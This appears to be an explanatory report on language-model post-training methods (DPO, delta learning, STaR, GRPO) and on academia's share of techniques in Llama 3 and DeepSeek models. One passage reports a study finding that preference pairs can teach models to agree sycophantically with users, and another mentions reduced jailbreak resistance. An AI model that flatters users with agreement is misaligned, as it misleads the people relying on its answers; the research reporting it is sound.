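RLHF is hard to run. A reliable reward model is difficult to train, and a poor one can make the language model worse, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training, and usually keeps four networks in memory. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

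Let y_w be the preferred answer to a prompt x, and y_l the rejected one. RLHF assumes that the chance of someone preferring y_w depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w preferred) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

It then looks for the model π whose answers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises the model for drifting from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

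This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each old probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely, with r/β equal to 1.1 and 0. The multipliers are about 3 and 1, so the new probabilities are 75% and 25%.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned around to give the reward, a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out:

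r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so the Z(x) terms cancel. DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and adjusts it to make the observed preferences as likely as possible:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The reward model has disappeared, and the developer can train on a fixed set of pairs much as in supervised fine-tuning.

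DPO can make preferred answers less likely even as its loss improves. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693. It falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. It falls to the same value if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer one-eighth as likely.

Rafailov's group tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. Meta then used DPO at a much larger scale, in six rounds of post-training for Llama 3. It reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Meta also added a term to the training loss to stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

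More recent recipes differ on whether to use DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, notes that most recent work on reasoning models had left out preference training. Ai2 kept it, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO is still worth using because it takes less compute than methods that generate answers during training, works where no program can check the answer, and prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

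Ai2 tested the last of these on its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Post-training stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

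Leaving DPO out of the full recipe lowered the average score by 2.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise. Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it, although the report claims that it brings greater improvements after DPO. DPO gave the model a higher score before reinforcement learning, and most of that advantage remained afterward.

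### Delta learning: from a university to Olmo 3

Ai2 chose the pairs for this DPO stage using an idea from earlier that year. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that preference training mainly needs a difference in quality (the delta) between two answers, even if neither is better than what the model being trained already writes. The team came from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University, so the work counts as mixed here.

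Geng and colleagues set out to simplify the recipe for Tülu 3, a set of models that Ai2 post-trained in 2024. In that recipe, a pool of 22 models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models from one family and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This assumption matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs.

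*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides about getting the method into Olmo 3, illustrates the effect with GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. The student, an 8-billion-parameter model, initially scored 76.0%. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 75.7%, and the rejected ones from a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 44.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on weak answers lowered the student's score to 70.3% or 46.4%, apparently for the larger and the smaller model's answers respectively. DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, higher than either model that wrote the answers.

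A pair of Qwen models did better still, raising the student's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data gave an average of 63.0, and generating the answers with the Qwen pair took about 6% as much computation.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a toy experiment with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, the model averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it averaged 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. DPO had trained the model to write more headings without setting a limit on the number.

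The paper also proves a version of this for a simple classifier, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction θ*. If θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one, both of length 1, training pushes the student along θ_c − θ_r. The better teacher is closer to θ*, so this difference points partly towards θ* even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in a space with thousands of dimensions this push is nearly at right angles to the student's own error and rarely makes it worse. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem covers at least 90% of teacher pairs once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting it.

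The difference does not always help. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Students improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. During that training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, which is the weakness in DPO's loss described above. The best Qwen pair also lowered the student's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger model in that pair was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the pairs may have taught the student to be less resistant.

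Ai2 used delta learning to train both Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The released models used strong answers as well as weak ones. For Think, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, and the rejected ones came from Qwen3 0.6B, which averaged 35.1. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 70.3. Fine-tuning it on the chosen answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This supports the claim that contrast matters, but it is little evidence on whether weak answers are enough.

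For Instruct, Ai2 first tried updating the older method with a better judge and stronger models. The new data did no better than the old, probably because all the answers were good, so those in each pair differed little in quality. The team then always included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Adding pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B improved the results further.

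Geng and Lambert describe several problems that the original research had not prepared them for:

- Development models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. *Olmo 3* describes filters that removed mentions of other developers from the chosen answers.
- Larger models write longer answers, so the student learned to write at length. It seemed to make up more, although its scores on hallucination tests had improved. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.
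- One fine-tuned model scored lower than another but came out far ahead after DPO. Choosing the best model at each stage could therefore give a worse final model.
- Training at larger scale failed in new ways, and the team had to change how it split the model across GPUs and how the GPUs communicated.

Geng presented a workshop version of the idea in spring 2025, and it reached a released model, Olmo 3, well under a year later. Conditions were unusually favourable because some of the paper's authors also worked at Ai2. Olmo 3 is not a frontier model, and no frontier developer is known to use the method.

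Later work questions what the student really learns from such pairs. Curci and colleagues point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction p_r, a rule that looks only at bullet points picks the chosen answer with probability

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

When preference data comes from only two models, the student model can learn their difference in style instead of quality. For example, if a stylistic feature appears in 80% of the preferred model's responses and 30% of the other's, choosing the response with that feature, and guessing when both or neither have it, gives the right answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, preference data from many models raised the average of four benchmarks by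 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the student models tested.

Geng and colleagues had found that a single pair matched the judged data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so the size of the student or the choice of pair may explain some of the disagreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested Olmo 3 and models retrained on such pairs, and argues that they can learn a tendency to agree with the user from data unrelated to agreement.

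### Learning from correct answers

A model can also produce its own training data if something can check its answers. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published a simple way to do this, called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat with the improved model. When an attempt fails, they show the model the right answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and add that reasoning to the training data without the hint.

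"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning the model had generated itself that led to correct answers. GPT-J then scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. However, it uses wrong attempts only to choose which problems to retry with a hint, whereas full reinforcement learning can also make those attempts less likely. Ai2 and the University of Washington named the full version "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their Tülu 3 report of November 2024. They replaced the reward model with a program that checked mathematical answers and compliance with precise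 instructions, and trained the model with PPO.

The name came from the mixed team behind the Tülu 3 report, but OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. It had released o1 two months before the report and said that it had trained the model to reason this way, but it did not publish the method. OpenAI therefore can't have got the idea from the Tülu 3 report, though the report may have helped developers who had no such programme.

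DeepSeek published the best-known algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024. Three of its main authors were students on internships, but the paper had no university supervisor among its authors, so it counts as industry work. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves the cost of this network by sampling a group of answers to each problem and comparing each reward r_i with the group's average:

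A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so before the division the right answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying GRPO to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, using simple rules to check the answers and no fine-tuning beforehand. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the company also collected about 600,000 examples of reasoning from a partly trained model, filtering out the bad ones, and fine-tuned the base model again. This step closely resembles STaR, but filtering a model's own answers had become common by then, so DeepSeek may have got the idea elsewhere.

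Teams of company and university researchers soon modified GRPO, which a company had developed. A group from Sea AI Lab and universities in Singapore recommended no longer dividing each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation. With eight answers, the division multiplies these differences by 2 when half the answers are right but by about 3 when only one is right or only one is wrong, so very hard and very easy problems get extra weight. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, skips groups in which every answer earned the same reward. *Olmo 3* adopted both changes.

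Reinforcement learning on large models is expensive for a university. Ai2 used 28 nodes of H100 GPUs for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 20 of those nodes only generated answers. Engineering improvements, including a published technique for updating the model's weights while it is still generating answers, raised generation speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

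In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, tested whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new. They compared base models with versions trained this way, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k as high as 1,024.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each one at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, the model's average success rate with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, while its average with 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

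Yue's group found that the trained models solved more problems than the base models when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened on tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

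One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue's group checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found that the base models usually had valid reasoning in at least one attempt. But a group led by Microsoft Research Asia required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and found that the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

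Researchers at NVIDIA argued instead that most studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, and it learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Ai2's experience also suggests that longer training helps. Ai2 extended the run for its 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1, and performance had not fully levelled off. However, average scores like these can't show whether the model learned new solutions or found old ones more reliably.

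On current evidence, Yue's finding probably holds for short training runs on small and medium-sized models. It is a weak guide to frontier models, whose developers can run far more reinforcement learning. DPO may also behave differently. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO improved pass@k on AIME for every k up to 32, which the team took as a sign that the model could solve more problems than before. The preference pairs included answers from a stronger model, which gave the model being trained something new to learn from. However, 32 attempts are too few for a proper comparison with Yue's results.

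*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by the University of Washington, Ai2 and others, compared how training with different rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards, which carried no information about the answers, still raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

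The researchers suggested that training had brought out behaviors Qwen had already learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in code. A group led from Fudan University offered another explanation, that the test problems were probably in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. Many academic papers on reinforcement learning had used Qwen models and MATH-500, so some of the improvements they reported may not carry over to other models.

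### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models rarely say which post-training methods they use. OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune its models with DPO in December 2024, but that doesn't establish whether it uses DPO on its own models. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason, but not whether its algorithm resembles GRPO.

Lambert told Turing Post that many of the people at these companies who could explain the work can't talk about it. He described frontier post-training as complex, with many models and hard decisions about the order of the stages, and said that academia was in "a lull of influence". He expects university research to matter more in the long run because it can explore in ways that companies can't. Lambert works on open models outside the closed companies, so his opinion is that of an informed outsider. It is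 also hard to tell from a finished model which post-training methods were used, since different methods can produce similar behaviour.

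## Counting who invented the techniques in a model's report

The report on an open-weight model names many of the techniques its developer used and cites papers for most of them. Looking up the affiliations listed on those papers gives an estimate of the share of techniques that came from academia. For pretraining in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, that share is between a sixth and a third, depending mostly on how one counts papers that universities and companies wrote together.

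### The procedure

1. Choose a model with a detailed report, and read the reports on its predecessors too, because new models inherit much of their design. Barnett also went through the two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V2.
2. List the techniques the developer actually used. Reports also cite methods that the developer rejected or used only for comparison. DeepSeek, for example, cites QK-clip in *DeepSeek-V4* to explain why it did not need it.
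3. Find the paper that introduced each technique. The quickest way is to take the paper that the developer cites. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, a comparison of companies for Epoch AI, looked for the earliest publication they could find among the citations. This takes longer but gives less credit to people who popularised an existing idea.
4. Record the employers printed on the first version of the paper, because later versions can mislead. OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers, linked the AlexNet image-recognition network to OpenAI because it listed a 2017 reprint, and one of the authors had joined OpenAI by then. Cottier and colleagues removed the entry by hand, since the original paper had no company authors.
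5. Count the papers in each group, and give the academic share as a range, without and with the mixed papers.

### Barnett's 36 techniques

Barnett lists 24 pretraining techniques for Llama 3 and 17 for DeepSeek-V3. Five appear in both lists, leaving 36 distinct techniques. He codes seven of these (19%) as academic: byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention, ring attention, the DataComp-LM work on high-quality data, and warp specialization, a 2014 method from Stanford for giving different groups of GPU threads different jobs. The academic share is 6 of 24 for Llama 3 and 3 of 17 for DeepSeek-V3.

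Barnett's table has no category for mixed teams, so every joint paper counts as either academic or industry. By the employers printed on the papers, six of the 36 were joint work:

- DataComp-LM had authors at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute as well as at many universities. Barnett codes it as academic.
- LLM.int8(), a method for running large models with 8-bit numbers, came from the University of Washington, Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and a French university.
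- PTD-P, a scheme for splitting a model across thousands of GPUs, came from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft.
- ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the training work from GPUs to ordinary processors and memory, came from Microsoft and the University of California, Merced.
- DeepSeekMoE had authors at DeepSeek and Peking University. It is a form of mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks.
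- DeepSeek's method for spreading tokens evenly among those sub-networks also had a Peking University professor among its authors.

Barnett codes the last five as industry. Separating the mixed teams gives these counts:

| Category | Techniques | Academic (Barnett) | Academic (recount) | Mixed (recount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
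| Efficiencies | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling training | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Training | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 7 (19%) | 6 (17%) | 6 (17%) |

The range is therefore 17% to 33%. Barnett's 19% is near the bottom because he counted most of the joint papers as industry papers.

Universities deserve more credit for some of the joint papers than for others. LLM.int8(), PTD-P and ZeRO-Offload each had a doctoral student as first author, whereas most of DeepSeekMoE's authors worked for DeepSeek. The affiliations printed on a paper can also omit a second job. Ring attention had three Berkeley authors, one of whom, Matei Zaharia, was also chief technology officer of the software company Databricks. Counting ring attention as mixed for that reason would lower the low figure to 14% and leave the high figure at 33%.

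The results also differ by category, although the numbers are small. Universities did worst in scaling laws (experiments on how to divide compute between model size and data) and scaling training (methods for spreading a run over many GPUs). Research in both usually needs a lot of hardware. The PTD-P experiments used the equivalent of about 1,500 A100 GPUs, which may be why the Stanford researchers worked with NVIDIA.

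### How much compute the techniques took to develop

Barnett built his catalogue to study whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He used the experiments in the original papers to calculate how many of the 36 techniques researchers could still have developed under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, as would a cap of eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

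This estimate could be too high or too low. Researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, so the caps might have ruled out fewer techniques than estimated. But the estimate mostly leaves out later tests on larger models, and a developer might not have adopted a technique without them.

Judging by Barnett's figures, compute also seems to be only part of the reason for the small academic share. Of the 36 techniques, 18 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and nine of those took a negligible amount. The 18 include six of the seven techniques that Barnett codes as academic, but also 12 of the 29 he codes as industry. Five of those 12 needed more than eight H100s, though only for short tests. The other seven, including the Transformer, needed eight or fewer. University groups could have run the published experiments for these seven, but people at companies did the work first.

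Compute may matter more in future. For techniques that took a significant amount of compute, the amount used in the original experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The amount of compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. After five years at these rates, the experiments would use about 100 times as much compute, while a dollar would buy less than four times as much.

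If the trend continues to 2028, the median technique of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time.

However, the growth rate comes from a small sample and leaves out the nine techniques that took almost no compute. People can also still develop an important optimizer on a single machine with eight GPUs, as they did with Muon.

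### The parts of the Transformer

Barnett counts the Transformer as one industry technique. Its authors did the work at Google, so this is correct under the rules here. But they combined parts that other people had published in the previous three years:

| Part | What it does | First public | Authors and employers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets a translation model look back at every word of the source sentence | 2014 | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, at Jacobs University Bremen and the Université de Montréal | Academic |
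| Adam | Adjusts the step size for each weight | 2014 | Diederik Kingma at the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba at the University of Toronto | Academic |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research | Industry |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a standard size | 2016 | Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, with Hinton also at Google | Mixed |

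Earlier translation models used attention alongside a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. The Google team removed the recurrent network and relied on attention to connect the words. GPUs could then process all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train much larger models.

How a study codes authors' affiliations can greatly affect who gets credit. Cottier and colleagues name layer normalisation as one of Google's most widely adopted innovations, although two of its three authors worked only at the University of Toronto and the third, Hinton, worked at both. They compare only companies, so they don't credit the university.

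Replacing the single entry for the Transformer with five, one for each of its four parts and one for Google's combination of them, brings the list to 40 techniques. The academic share rises to 20%, or 38% counting mixed teams. Even this modest increase overstates the universities' contribution, because Adam and layer normalisation are now used mainly in the form of AdamW and RMSNorm, which are already on Barnett's list.

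Someone could repeat this for the other 35 techniques and then for the techniques those built on. All of these models rely on backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) credits its formal introduction to researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University. Academic work lies behind nearly everything if the count goes back far enough, but that does little to help a forecaster predict what next year's academic research will contribute. The count should therefore stop after the same number of generations for every technique.

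### A model from 2026

DeepSeek-V4 is a good test of whether these shares have changed, because its report describes the design in detail. The count below covers the architecture and the optimizer, which correspond to Barnett's architecture and training categories. It includes techniques for which DeepSeek cites a paper, and two forms of attention the company introduced with the model.

| Who developed it | Techniques | Number |
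|---|---|---|
| Universities and public institutes | AdamW; Nesterov momentum, a 1983 method for speeding up optimization | 2 |
| Mixed teams | DeepSeekMoE; DeepSeek's method for balancing the sub-networks; attention sinks, which let an attention head ignore most of the text; Muon | 4 |
| DeepSeek alone | Compressed sparse attention; heavily compressed attention; DeepSeek Sparse Attention; constrained hyper-connections | 4 |
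| Other companies | The Transformer; rotary position embedding; multi-query attention; hash routing; multi-token prediction; hyper-connections | 6 |

Two of the 16 techniques (13%) are academic, and six (38%) are academic or mixed. In the recount of Barnett's architecture and training categories, 2 of 14 (14%) are academic and 4 of 14 (29%) are academic or mixed. These figures are too close to show a change, since recoding one technique moves the newer share by six percentage points. Some codes are also debatable. For example, DeepSeek cites four papers for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, and the table uses the Meta paper that Barnett chose.

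Both purely academic techniques are old. AdamW dates from 2017 and Nesterov momentum from 1983, when Yurii Nesterov worked at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The more recent university contributions all came from teams that included company researchers. This could mean that academics now need company partners to develop architectures and optimizers, but 16 techniques from one developer are weak evidence. The count also leaves out methods for using hardware better, such as FlashAttention and ring attention, which are more recent academic successes.

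One of the DeepSeek entries relies on academic mathematics. Hyper-connections, which came from ByteDance, widen the path that carries information from layer to layer and use a matrix to mix its channels. DeepSeek found that stacking many of these layers often made training unstable. It therefore restricted the matrix to non-negative numbers, with every row and column adding up to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. It brings the sums close to 1 through 20 rounds of rescaling the columns and then the rows. This procedure is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which two mathematicians published in 1967.

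*DeepSeek-V4* names the algorithm without citing a paper for it. It also cites no paper for RMSNorm or for SwiGLU, which a Google researcher introduced. Adding these three techniques raises the academic share to 4 of 19 (21%), or 8 of 19 (42%) if mixed teams are included. Counting only cited techniques misses those that have become too standard to cite, many of which are academic.

Reports also focus on what is new. DeepSeek says that details it does not specify for DeepSeek-V4 are the same as in DeepSeek-V3. The architecture overview in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* emphasizes new versions of the company's own designs, including a second version of compressed sparse attention and revised constrained hyper-connections. Counting only the techniques in that overview would make the academic share look smaller, even if the model kept most of the older academic techniques.

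### Building models and inventing their parts

Universities' role looks much smaller in studies of who builds models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Epoch selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from industry, five from joint teams, two from other organisations and one (about 1%) from academia. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch found no notable models from academia in 2024.

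Liang and colleagues studied 173 language and vision models that each had at least 1,000 citations and state-of-the-art performance when they appeared. Academic teams produced most of the best models around 2012, but in 2022 they produced two, while industry teams produced 25. The study counted mixed teams separately.

The 1% for building models and the 17% to 33% for inventing techniques measure different things. Building a notable model mostly requires money, chips and engineers, while inventing one of its parts may take a few people and a small experiment. Models are classified by who built them, so Llama 3 would count as an industry model even if all 24 techniques on Barnett's list had come from universities.

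As training becomes more expensive, academics can therefore produce a smaller share of models while still inventing the same share of techniques. But some problems appear only in large training runs, such as the runaway attention scores that led Moonshot to develop QK-clip. Researchers who never train large models are less likely to discover these problems and may find it harder to test solutions.

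The count by Cottier and colleagues comes closer to measuring invention. They took the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023 and recorded which innovations each one used. The models used Google's innovations most often and OpenAI's about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. The study counts DeepMind separately from Google. Google, OpenAI and Meta developed most of the innovations the researchers identified.

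Their method gives more weight to widely used techniques, which is an advantage over a list from one or two models. However, the ranking includes only companies, so it cannot show the academic share. The study also counts some joint papers, such as the one on layer normalisation, as company work.

### Errors in the count

Developers tend to cite their own work. Barnett notes that DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 techniques he lists for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks this overstates the Chinese share. Meta developed 4 of the 24 for Llama 3. Removing all nine leaves 27 techniques, of which 22% are academic and 37% academic or mixed. But this correction is too strong, because the companies did develop and use these methods.

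A bigger problem is that a developer describes its own small changes in more detail than other people's. Barnett lists both OpenAI's method for training a model to fill in missing text and DeepSeek's later test of that method. He also lists both Meta's and DeepSeek's versions of multi-token prediction, so two ideas take up four of the 36 places. Merging each pair changes the range only slightly, to between 18% and 35%, but the effect could be larger for a developer that divides its work into many named parts.

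Companies may also favour each other's papers. Liang and colleagues found an "industry bubble" in which industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams, while academic teams cite both groups more evenly. If the engineers who write technical reports do the same, they will sometimes cite a company's paper for an idea that university researchers published earlier. Looking for the earliest publication would correct some of these cases.

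Closed models leave a more serious gap, because the most capable models are among the least documented. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as parameter counts, about several of their largest models.

The missing techniques probably include many that companies invented and kept secret, which would make the true academic share lower. Suppose a closed model used all 24 techniques on the Llama 3 list and another 24 that its developer had invented but never published. Under Barnett's coding, the academic share would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Closed developers may also use academic methods without saying so, but those methods are public, so they are more likely than secret ones to appear in an open-weight model's report.

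Finally, the count gives every technique the same weight, so SentencePiece, a convenient program for splitting text into tokens, counts as much as the Transformer. If the Transformer were worth as much as the other 35 techniques on Barnett's list put together, the academic share on his coding would be 10%. If FlashAttention were worth that much instead, the share would be 59%.

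## Weighing techniques by the compute they save

Compute-equivalent gain weights each technique by the training compute it saves instead of counting them all equally. In the most detailed breakdown of progress up to 2023, the move to the Transformer accounts for nearly three-quarters of the explained gain. Academia's share therefore depends mostly on who gets credit for that step.

### Measuring the gain

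A researcher can measure a gain directly by training models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same validation loss (the prediction error on text held back from training). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the loss of the old method with C FLOP. If the gain depends on scale, f changes with C.

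Gains from successive methods multiply, so each method's share of the compute saved depends on the order in which developers adopt them. Suppose one method halves the compute and another cuts it by a factor of 50, so together they reduce 100 units to 1. If developers adopt the weaker method first, it saves 50 units and the stronger one saves 49. In the other order, the weaker method saves 1 unit and the stronger one saves 98. Using logarithms removes this dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. The weaker method's share is then ln 2 / ln 100, or 15%, whichever comes first.

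### The estimate of 22,000

Nobody has retrained every language model of the past decade, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked from existing test results. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known parameters N, training tokens D and publication year Y, and fitted a formula for the loss L on standard texts:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

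N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A model published a year later behaves as if it had e^a times as many parameters (N) and e^b times as much data (D). Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

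Over roughly ten years, that comes to about 14 halvings, or a factor of 22,000, which later researchers have tried to explain. This figure is very uncertain, since a halving time of 14 months would give a factor of about 300 over the same period, and one of 5 months would give about 8 million.

The formula also assumes that all developers were equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is clearly false. He cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, which implies that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho still thinks progress is fast. His best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

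### Taking the Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to find the 22,000 by experiment. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
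| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, an older activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | Negligible |

Two academic techniques, RMSNorm and AdamW, rank near the bottom of Barnett's list when compared with the methods they replaced. AdamW does much better when compared with plain gradient descent, but most of that gain comes from Adam, which is also academic. The gain may also be overestimated, since other researchers have found settings that bring plain gradient descent much closer to Adam.

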